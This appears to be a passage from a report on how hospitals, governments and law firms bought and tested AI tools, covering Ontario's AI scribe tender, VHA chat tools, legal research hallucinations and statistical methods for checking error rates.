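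Adopting the wrong tool also delays finding a better one, because a hospital that switches on a weak alert tends to consider the problem solved and stop looking. Epic's first model was in use for about three years before the Michigan results appeared. If a tool as good as TREWS seems to be had been available in that time, the same hospital would have saved up to 100 lives by using it. Even without a better tool, nurses who check 22 patients a day because of a weak alert have less time for other patients.

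The choice depends largely on whether the buyer will see the tool's mistakes once it is in use. If a chest X-ray tool changes only the reading order, radiologists discover its errors the same day, and the hospital can switch it off. Starting early with close monitoring is sensible in that case, and the hospital may learn more from it than from another test on old images. The case for starting early is also stronger where the alternative is poor, as it was for Mongolian cancer patients without an oncologist. It is weakest for a tool such as a hiring test, which an employer can use for ten years without learning whom it wrongly rejected.

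### Small hospitals and shared tests

A 25-bed hospital cannot collect 100 sepsis cases in 12 days. It might see about 68 in a year, which is enough to detect an exaggerated AUROC but too few to check calibration precisely. With 68 cases and 2,232 other stays, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.034, and if the true value were 0.63 instead of 0.76, the hospital would notice about 95% of the time. If the seller can score last year's patients, the hospital does not have to wait a year, but it still has to label the cases.

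Many small hospitals have nobody to test a model locally. One good external study can sometimes nearly serve them all, but a hospital cannot tell before buying a model whether it will perform as well at a new site. Azamfirei and colleagues report that the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a risk score authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, had an AUROC of 0.80 in internal validation and 0.81 in external validation. They also report that the AUROC of a model for liver injury in sepsis patients fell from 0.838 to 0.721 when researchers tested it elsewhere.

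A tool that ranks patients well at every site can still need different settings from one site to another. The second Epic model's threshold for catching 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites. The published evidence also comes from fewer places than it seems to. Of the 34 studies that Lee and colleagues pooled, nine included data from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, and several others used earlier or later versions of it.

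A shared testing body and the hospitals could sensibly split the work. The shared body could choose the clinical definition, write the software that applies it, and test whether the tool can rank patients at all. Each hospital would then need only a short check that its data reach the tool correctly and that the threshold produces a manageable number of alerts. A bad result from the shared test would be more likely to hold across hospitals than a good one. After the Michigan study, every customer had reason to doubt the alert until its own data showed that it worked.

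Wong and colleagues did roughly this. The four health systems agreed on definitions, analysed their own patients separately and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. The same method could include smaller hospitals if someone else supplied the code and an analyst. Ostermayer and colleagues showed at Harris Health's two hospitals that a public health system does not need to be large to take part.

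Independent testing is harder to fund than to design. If a shared test costs $200,000, a hundred hospitals could pay $2,000 each, but each would rather let the others pay and then read the results. If the seller pays and picks the tester, the tester depends on the seller for its next job. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covered 36 devices that analyse images of the eye, a field where testing is left largely to the market. It found that 19% of the devices had no peer-reviewed evidence, and that only 38% of the published studies were independent of the manufacturer.

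Sellers could instead pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and the testing body would assign the testers and publish every result. Public money or membership fees would avoid the conflict of interest more completely. But membership fees would exclude the poorest hospitals unless someone subsidised them, and a new government can cut public funding.

### Contracts that allow a test

A hospital has the most influence over a seller before it signs the contract. The contract can entitle the hospital to every score with its timestamp, allow it to share and publish its findings, and make part of the price depend on a result that both sides have defined in advance. The shared definition matters because Epic and the Michigan researchers could each defend their own figure for the same model.

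The contract should also let the hospital leave without a penalty if the tool fails. It should require the seller to give notice before changing the version, so that the hospital can run the new version silently alongside the old one. MD Anderson had none of these protections when it paid IBM regardless of results. In return, sellers will reasonably ask for terms such as a deadline for the test and a chance to correct faults before the hospital cancels. A small hospital may not get these protections alone, which is another reason for hospitals to buy in groups.

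Contract terms do not help much when the software is free and already installed, as the sepsis alert was. The hospital then has to create its own checkpoint, for example by requiring a committee to see local test results before anyone switches on a new alert.

### What a test before launch would miss

A good test result may not hold after the tool, the patients or the staff change. Samsung ultrasound machines produced about 2% of the images in the original data for the Toronto kidney model, but about 15% by the first silent trial. The final model handled those images well, though the hospital had not changed its equipment as a test of the software. New drugs, a new record system or an epidemic can also change the data, and Kwong and colleagues include such events in their list of questions for a silent trial.

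Staff behaviour is even harder to predict. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, while staff at the Johns Hopkins hospitals evaluated 89% of the TREWS alerts. The commentary attributes much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, but notes that the two systems differed in too many ways to name a single cause. A silent trial at either place could have measured how accurate the alerts were, but not how many of them staff would read.

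Live monitoring can measure that, but it is worse at measuring accuracy, because the alerts can prompt the orders that define a sepsis case. A hospital can limit this problem by having clinicians review a random sample of records each year without seeing the alerts, or by withholding alerts from a few wards for longer.

### The missing failure rate

The ten cases in the table do not show how often such purchases go wrong. They are on record because somebody had a reason to look and the means to publish, whether a university with its own data, a journalist with leaked slides or an investor with a lawyer. Investigators seldom look at tools that work without trouble, or at tools whose failures nobody can see, such as a hiring test that rejects good applicants. The true failure rate could therefore be lower or higher than the table suggests.

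Published successes are also a selected group. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive main result. Researchers and companies tend to run trials of tools they already believe in, and disappointing trials are less likely to be published, so this does not mean that four out of five tools on the market work.

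Estimating a failure rate would require listing every tool that a group of institutions bought in a given year and testing them all by the same rules. The surveys of eye-imaging and radiology products come closest, because they start from a full list of what is on sale. But they count the products that lack evidence, and those products may still work.

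## What happened when institutions bought language-model tools?

In April 2025, the Canadian province of Ontario approved 20 AI scribes for its doctors to buy. All 20 had made mistakes in the tender's accuracy test, and the evaluators had recorded them. Unlike most of the hospitals that turned on Epic's sepsis alert, Ontario had its own test results, but its scoring rules gave them almost no influence on the decision.

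### A tender worth 530 points

Ontario's doctors had long asked for help with paperwork, and the province's Ministry of Health started a programme to bring them AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, ran the tender. It consulted the ministry, the health agency Ontario Health and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. Vendors that passed went on a list, and clinics and hospitals could buy from them at a discount. Doctors could also buy a scribe from a vendor that wasn't on the list.

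Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe VOR program created for Ontario doctors* (2025) quotes OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, who called the program's list of scribes "a curated selection built around real-world clinical needs". A doctor reading that could reasonably assume that inaccurate scribes had failed the evaluation.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) explains how the tender worked. In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met mandatory requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored each bidder out of 530 points, and any bidder with at least 371 was approved. The shares in the table are rounded.

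| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note templates, languages, several speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
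| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

The points for presence in Ontario depended on a vendor's local partners, its experience in the province, its ownership and the location of its headquarters. A vendor could also earn 53 points by signing Supply Ontario's contract without asking for changes, more than two and a half times the points available for accurate notes.

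No criterion had a minimum score, so a zero on one criterion did not by itself disqualify a bidder. For example, hypothetical Bidder A matches the average approved vendor on everything except accuracy, where it scores zero. Hypothetical Bidder B writes perfect notes and loses only one point elsewhere, but has no presence in Ontario.

| | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the notes | 0 | 20 |
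| Presence in Ontario | 136 | 0 |
| Everything else (maximum 351) | 257 | 350 |
| Total | 393 | 370 |
| Result | Approved | Rejected |

Presence in Ontario was worth 159 of the 530 points and the pass mark was 371, so a bidder with none of those 159 points needed full marks on everything else. A bidder could score zero on accuracy, bias and the whole security section and still pass with 407 points if it had full marks elsewhere.

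A province may have good reasons to favour local firms, which can be easier to reach when something breaks. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. But the mandatory stage relied on the vendors' own declarations, so it did not check accuracy.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future tenders, which would solve most of the problem however the criteria are weighted. If it had required 70% for accuracy, matching the overall pass mark, at least three of the 20 vendors would have failed. With fewer failures, the vendors' average accuracy score would have been higher than the actual 12 out of 20.

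The rejected bidders included Heidi, an Australian company that says clinicians were using its scribe in 1.5 million Canadian consultations a month. In an open letter, Heidi asked Canadian clinicians to press for a review of the decision. It also mentioned that it had set up a Canadian subsidiary and was still choosing its first office there. Heidi's scores are not public, so it is unclear whether it was left off the list because of its weak local presence or for another reason.

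Heidi is on the current list in Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*. In January 2026, Supply Ontario (2026) reopened the tender only to new vendors, so the original 20 did not have to take a new test.

### Two simulated consultations

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran their scribes on the recordings and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

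| Type of error | Approved vendors, out of 20 | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 | Referrals for therapy, blood tests, "no masses found" |
| Wrong information | 12 | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed |
| Missing details | 17 in at least one note, 6 in both | Key facts about the patient's mental health |

Some of these errors could harm patients. A doctor who later reads "no masses found" will assume that a colleague examined the patient for masses and found none, although nobody in the recording discussed them.

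The table counts the vendors that made each error, not the notes that contained it. Twelve of the 20 vendors (60%) named the wrong drug in at least one of their two notes, so between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes had the wrong drug, depending on how many vendors got it wrong twice. Eleven vendors left details out of one note and six left them out of both, so exactly 23 of the 40 notes had missing details.

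Even these shares are weak evidence of error rates in ordinary practice, because all 40 notes came from two conversations. A single drug with a confusing name could have caused errors by most of the scribes. Two notes per vendor are also too few to rank the vendors. The test did show that serious errors turned up readily.

The test was also easier to pass than necessary because vendors processed the recordings out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have run each one repeatedly and submitted the best result. If a scribe writes a faultless note one time in three, a vendor that runs it six times and submits the best note will show evaluators a fault only about 9% of the time, compared with two times in three for a single run. The Auditor General of Ontario did not report that any vendor had done this, but recommended live demonstrations to rule it out.

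Supply Ontario had chosen the recordings itself, so it could have made the test stronger with little extra effort by watching the vendors process them. Canada Health Infoway later ran a national scribe programme and did include live demonstrations. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that the programme offered up to 10,000 funded licences and that more than 10,000 clinicians registered within two weeks, so the extra step evidently did not deter vendors or doctors.

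### Documents that never arrived

Supply Ontario also asked bidders for security documents. These included a threat risk assessment, which looks for weaknesses an attacker could use, and a privacy impact assessment, which covers the handling of personal information. Bidders could send the documents or say when they would have them.

Eleven of the 20 approved vendors sent no outside security audit or certificate, and five did not send the two assessments. All of them declared that they kept the necessary documents. Supply Ontario nevertheless tells buyers on its page that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification".

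When a vendor did send an outside audit, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it listed any problems, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. They took the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. Vendors had to describe their procedures for dealing with bias but did not have to show any results, such as how well the scribe understood patients with different accents.

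Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Toronto family doctors who use AI scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on vendor claims is a more important finding than the hallucinations. A doctor who spots the wrong drug in a note can correct it, but can't check where the vendor keeps the recording.

The website of ADGScribe, an approved vendor, carried praise attributed to two doctors, David Mehta and James Wellington. Giancola and Vescera report in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news* that neither is registered to practise anywhere in Canada, and that their photographs appear on other websites under different names. The company did not answer their questions. Most provinces let anyone search their register of doctors online, so an evaluator could have raised the same doubts in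 an afternoon.

### The minister's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that doctors always review the notes before making a decision. In CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, Crawford also said the errors arose only in testing and that the software was "not actually in operational use with doctors". The auditor general, Shelley Spence, answered that her own doctor had used an AI scribe at a recent appointment.

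The errors came from a test, as Crawford said, but the products that made them had been on the approved list for a year, and a spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 Ontario physicians were using a scribe. Crawford said that doctors who used one saved five to seven hours a week, though CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* gives his figure as about five hours. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports that a US study of five academic centres found a much smaller saving of 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care.

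The main safeguard is review by the doctor, and OntarioMD told doctors in its guidelines to do it. But the AI scribes did not have to include a prompt for doctors to confirm their review, so nobody could tell how often doctors did one. Supply Ontario said it would look into requiring this confirmation in future tenders.

Doctors who use scribes say that reviewing the notes works. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that his scribe had once recorded a patient from Iran as coming from Iraq, and someone who had two alcoholic drinks a week as a non-drinker. He corrected both errors. He also gets home half an hour earlier and can look at his patients while they talk. The auditor did not recommend that doctors stop using scribes.

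The spokesperson also said there were no known reports of patient harm. This is somewhat reassuring, but a wrong dose or missed diagnosis would be counted as a scribe error only if somebody traced it to the note and knew a scribe had written it.

### How old were the tested versions?

Critics also objected that the audit judged obsolete software. The consultant Will Falk says in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that the industry has long known that "2024-era scribes hallucinated". Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, told Glauser that the tests were done in 2024 and that the models have improved greatly since.

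Published accounts disagree about when the tests took place. Canadian Healthcare Technology states that Ontario recommended the 20 scribes in 2024, but the list took effect on 27 April 2025. The C.D. Howe Institute places the tests after the procurement and describes them as covering tools in use up to summer 2025. The audit report gives no date but clearly places the tests within the procurement, before the approvals. Heidi's letter, written in 2025 after the decision, says the process had begun six months earlier. The tests therefore most likely took place between late 2024 and April 2025.

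The results were at least a year old when the auditor published them in May 2026, so they are a poor guide to how accurate the scribes are now. But Supply Ontario had these results, for these versions, when it approved the vendors, which makes them good evidence for judging that decision. Repeating the test would show whether newer versions are better. Supply Ontario already has the recordings and would need only the evaluators' time.

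Falk's stronger argument for the list was that if governments do not manage the use of scribes, doctors will turn to consumer tools that nobody has examined. More than a quarter of Canadian physicians now use a scribe, he said. The audit describes an example from September 2024, before the list existed. An unapproved transcription tool belonging to a former employee of an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

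Staff may keep using other AI tools after their institution approves one. Ontario's civil service had approved one AI chat tool, Microsoft Copilot Chat, but it accounted for only 6% of staff's use of AI chat websites between April and August 2025.

England set a stricter rule for AI scribes in April 2025, when its National Health Service told hospitals and doctors to use only those registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. This is the lowest risk class, and makers largely assess their own products, so registration alone is not an independent test. The health service also requires vendors to meet clinical standards meant to establish accuracy.

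### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans, skipped the testing stage for a different kind of tool. Its parent department, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), gave its staff two general-purpose chat tools, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and VA GPT, which the department had built itself, and cleared both for use with patient information. A doctor can paste in a patient's information, ask for a document such as a discharge summary, and copy the answer into the medical record.

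The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) found that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of its generative AI tools. The officials who introduced them had not coordinated with the VHA's National Center for Patient Safety. The Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog, thought this risky enough to issue a warning before it had finished its review.

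The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, in June 2026. According to the report, the department could not measure how much staff used the tools for clinical work, so the inspectors looked at an application where staff shared their favourite instructions. Of the 135 instructions there, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising records and 6 for other purposes. The instructions staff chose to share may differ from those they use most often.

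At the same time, the VHA was trying out a purpose-built scribe, Ambient AI Scribe, under much stricter rules. Federal agencies must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which includes AI that is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's health. The department classified the scribe as high-impact, but not the chat tools.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
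|---|---|---|
| Typical clinical use | Drafts notes from a consultation | Draft notes and summaries from pasted text |
| Classed as high-impact | Yes | No |
| Testing before launch | Required | Not required |
| Monitoring for errors and harm | Required | Not required |
| Training | Required, with an assessment | General training and tips |

The department's AI leaders defended the difference by comparing the chat tools to a search engine, where users are responsible for what they do with the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine points to other people's pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record. The leaders' position is easier to understand for a tool that staff also use to draft emails. A department can sensibly leave such a tool unclassified for office work and still set conditions for using it to write clinical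 notes.

To show what could go wrong, the inspectors cited a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues of clinical notes written by an LLM. Hallucinations made up 1.5% of the sentences, and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about 0.7% of all sentences. A 30-sentence note would have roughly an 18% chance of containing at least one such error if errors occur independently, and a lower chance if they cluster in a few notes. The LLM also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences in the source, and 17% of those omissions were serious.

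Nobody had measured the VHA's own error rate, which could be higher or lower depending on the tool and how staff word their instructions. At the time of the review, the tools could not search the web, so they could have given outdated answers about drugs or guidelines. The VHA has since said that Copilot Chat can search the web.

Staff had no good way to report mistakes either. The VHA's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This does not show that the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and the records did not show which notes a chat tool had helped to write. A safety manager who investigated a wrong dose would file it as a medication error. The patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had not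 decided.

VA leaders said they had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. They were partly following an April 2025 memo in which the White House budget office told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI. One leader took this to mean they should "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". But the memo also told agencies to manage risks in proportion to the possible harm.

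The report describes no cases of chat tools harming patients. The VHA accepted two of the report's three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third. It plans to have rules for clinical use of chat tools by April 2027. It has also given the patient safety centre a seat on the committee that assesses AI, and the centre is working on an AI category for safety reports.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They wrote standard instructions, which colleagues reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the originals. The VHA had not asked doctors to take any of these steps when they wanted a summary of a patient's history.

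### Legal research without hallucinations?

Lawyers were among the first professionals to learn about chatbot hallucinations publicly, when courts punished some of them for citing invented cases. Legal publishers then sold research tools that were supposed to prevent this. These tools search the publisher's database for relevant cases and statutes, and an LLM then writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on its own content.

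Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 preprint published in a journal in 2025. They wrote 202 questions and fixed their analysis plan in advance. Some questions were ordinary legal research, some depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law, and some contained a false assumption that the tool should have corrected. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was factually wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

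Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. A second Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general LLM without a legal database, which hallucinated on 43%. With 202 questions, chance could move Westlaw's hallucination rate by six or seven percentage points in either direction.

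The result for LexisNexis depends on what "hallucination-free" means. The company said it had promised only that its linked citations would lead to real documents. A tool can meet that standard and still cite a real case for a rule the court rejected. Such an error might be harder for a lawyer to catch than an invented case, because the link works.

The first version of the preprint did not cover Westlaw's tool. The researchers said they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead because Thomson Reuters had turned down their requests for access. Thomson Reuters objected that this product was built for practical guidance and did not suit many of the questions. It then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. A law firm relying on the first version would have had no figures for the product it was most likely to buy.

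Thomson Reuters replied that its tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests on the kinds of questions its customers ask. Both figures could be correct, since the researchers had deliberately included difficult questions and questions with false assumptions. But the researchers described their questions and marking in detail, while outsiders could not check the company's. A firm could have found out how accurate the tool was for its own work by asking it 50 questions from past cases during a trial subscription.

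AI has done better in newer tests. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a study that compared three legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The study did not include Lexis+ AI or Westlaw, so it cannot show how much those two had improved. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without AI. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool that searches a legal database, made about as many hallucination-type errors as students without AI, while those who used a general reasoning model made more.

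### An error rate below 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an LLM tool that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company their patients' data.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office alleged that the hallucination rates Pieces advertised were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's announcement misrepresented the agreement, which did not say that its products were unsafe. Pieces paid no fine, and no court ruled on whether the advertised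 rates were accurate.

A hospital would have had great difficulty noticing that the advertised rate of severe hallucinations was wrong. If its staff read 200 summaries a day, they would encounter one about every 16 months at the advertised rate, or one every five days if the real rate were 1 in 1,000. But they would catch these errors only by comparing each summary with the full record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save them. Confirming the advertised rate would require checking several hundred thousand summaries.

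The definition of "severe" matters just as much. Asgari and colleagues found serious hallucinations in about 0.7% of sentences, hundreds of times the rate that Pieces advertised. The two figures come from different tools and may count different things, so the gap does not prove that Pieces was wrong. A hospital could not have interpreted either number without knowing who decided which errors were severe, how many summaries they read, and whether they counted errors before or after staff corrected them.

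The settlement requires Pieces to provide much of this information. If it advertises such a rate, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor check the claim. The hospitals could have asked for the same explanation before they signed. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

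## How should a buyer test a language-model tool?

Many of the checks that would have exposed a weak sepsis alert also work on an AI scribe or a chat tool. The buyer still has to test on its own cases, measure the outcome it is paying for, and have people with no stake in the sale score the results.

The choice of test cases still matters. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified error in 31% of the 565 notes. The rate was 43% for British primary care consultations, in which real clinicians saw actors, and 18% for scenarios the researchers had written to induce errors. A hospital that writes its own test conversations may therefore underestimate the error rate, even if it tries to make them hard. Fox works for the company Composo, but the study tests none of its authors'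 products.

Other parts of the test have to change. A scribe writes free text, which has no single right answer. It may also write a different note from the same recording a month later, because an LLM's output varies from run to run and the vendor may have replaced the model.

### Scoring free text

Two doctors can write different but equally good notes of the same consultation, so a scorer can't simply compare the scribe's note with a single reference note. Clinicians' notes are also a poor standard to score against. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 reference notes from two public collections and found material discrepancies with the transcript in every one.

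The scorer instead starts from the recording and lists the facts it establishes, perhaps 25 or 30 for one consultation. Checking each fact against the note finds the omissions. Checking each statement in the note against the recording finds the inventions and distortions. These are some of the errors in the three scribes' notes:

| Kind of error | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
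| Omission | The clinician suspected gastroenteritis | Advice for the patient, but no diagnosis |
| Invention | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible | An aspirin allergy, in a patient with chest pain |
| Wrong dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
| Plan recorded as done | An ECG that staff still had to book | An ECG performed that day |
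| Ignored correction | The clinician proposed a thumb splint, then switched to a wrist brace | A thumb splint applied |

The scorer then grades each error by what could happen if nobody corrected it. Fox and colleagues used three grades: critical errors, which could change the patient's care or safety; supporting errors, which make the record worse without changing what happens next; and peripheral errors, which have no likely consequence. The most useful figure for a buyer is the share of notes with at least one critical error, because a total count would give ten trivial slips more weight than one invented allergy.

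That share depends heavily on how strict the scorers are. Fox and colleagues had one AI model review the same 1,295 possible errors under two instructions. The model confirmed errors in 28% of the notes when told to reject a possible error wherever it could defend the note, and in 97% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

Buyers need rules for borderline cases, such as whether a fact in the wrong section counts as recorded and whether a reasonable inference counts as an invention. When one vendor's researchers accepted reasonable inferences, their product's measured error rate fell from 35% of notes to 9%. A hospital should settle its rules before anyone sees a note, apply them to every bidder, and ask vendors which rules produced their advertised error rates.

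At least two clinicians should score each note separately, without knowing which product wrote it. They will often disagree. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether suspected errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Scorers should also read whole notes instead of checking a list of suspected errors. When Fox and colleagues gave two clinicians such lists, the clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items, including all 13 that the AI review had rejected.

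An error rate also needs a comparison, because doctors' own notes contain errors. In a Veterans Health Administration test, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and 30 raters scored the notes blind. UW Medicine reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. According to HealthDay, the gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Five visits is a small sample, though, and the clinicians may have taken more care than they would in a busy clinic.

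### Can another model do the scoring?

Scoring by hand is slow, so some vendors and buyers use a second LLM as a judge to check the note against the transcript. Such a judge is much better at finding incorrect text than omissions. Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that differed by one planted error and checked whether the judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Eight versions of the judge succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered text, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

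Making the model list the facts and then look for each one in the note helps, but not enough. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. If 100 of 500 notes had an omission, it would miss 63 of them and raise about 25 false alarms.

The error rate also depends on which model is the judge. Under the same strict instruction, one company's model confirmed errors in 28% of notes and another company's in 55%. A hospital can reasonably use a judge to flag possible invented details for clinicians to confirm, but clinicians have to search for omissions themselves.

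### How many clean notes are enough?

Suppose the scorers read n notes and find no critical errors. If each note has the same chance p of containing one, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a buyer checks n notes and finds no errors, the buyer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Finding no errors in 300 notes therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below 1%, but not a lower one. A claim of 1 in 100,000, such as Pieces Technologies made, needs about 300,000 summaries with no errors.

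A buyer can disprove such a claim with far fewer summaries. If the real rate were 1 in 1,000, a buyer who checked 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe hallucination. At the advertised rate, the chance would be 3%.

The approximation fails for very small samples, but the exact equation still works. Two clean notes are compatible with any error rate up to 78%. A scribe that made errors in 31% of its notes would write two clean notes nearly half the time. Even a perfect score in Ontario's two-conversation test would have ruled out only the worst products.

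Most tests will find some errors, and then the plausible range is wider:

| Notes with a critical error, out of 300 | Rate found | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

These figures assume that the scorers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, 300 apparently clean notes support an upper limit of 1.25% on the error rate, not 1%. The notes should also come from many doctors, because one doctor's accent or habits can cause the same mistake repeatedly.

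### Exam scores and real users

LLMs now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but a buyer can learn little from these scores about how well people do with the tool. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide how urgently to seek care. Some used one of three LLMs, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

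| | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Models, in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participants, after the conversation | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with LLMs. The groups did about equally well at judging urgency.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants were poor at picking the right one.

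Scores on exam questions did not predict this. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with LLMs that played patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to the human users' success.

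The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better alone. A buyer needs to test them with real users to find out whether the users would also do better. The participants were laypeople acting out a scenario, so the size of the gap does not carry over to doctors. But a doctor who pastes only half of a patient's history into a chat tool will also get advice based on only that half.

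### Do users know whether a tool helps them?

A buyer can easily ask staff whether a tool helps, but they may believe it speeds up their work when it slows them down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software projects the developers knew well, and chose at random which tasks allowed AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed.

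The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 and estimated that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, though the data are compatible with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers took 4% less time, which could be chance. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI.

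METR still considers developers' own estimates of a tool's benefit unreliable. Its trouble recruiting participants is also a reason for buyers to measure that benefit early, because once staff depend on a tool, few will agree to join the group that works without it.

Doctors seem to overestimate the time that scribes save, too. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that most users thought they saved hours each week, while software logs showed savings of 13.6 minutes a day, or just over an hour a week. The logs covered only frequent users, so the average for all users may have been smaller.

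### Is human review a reliable safeguard?

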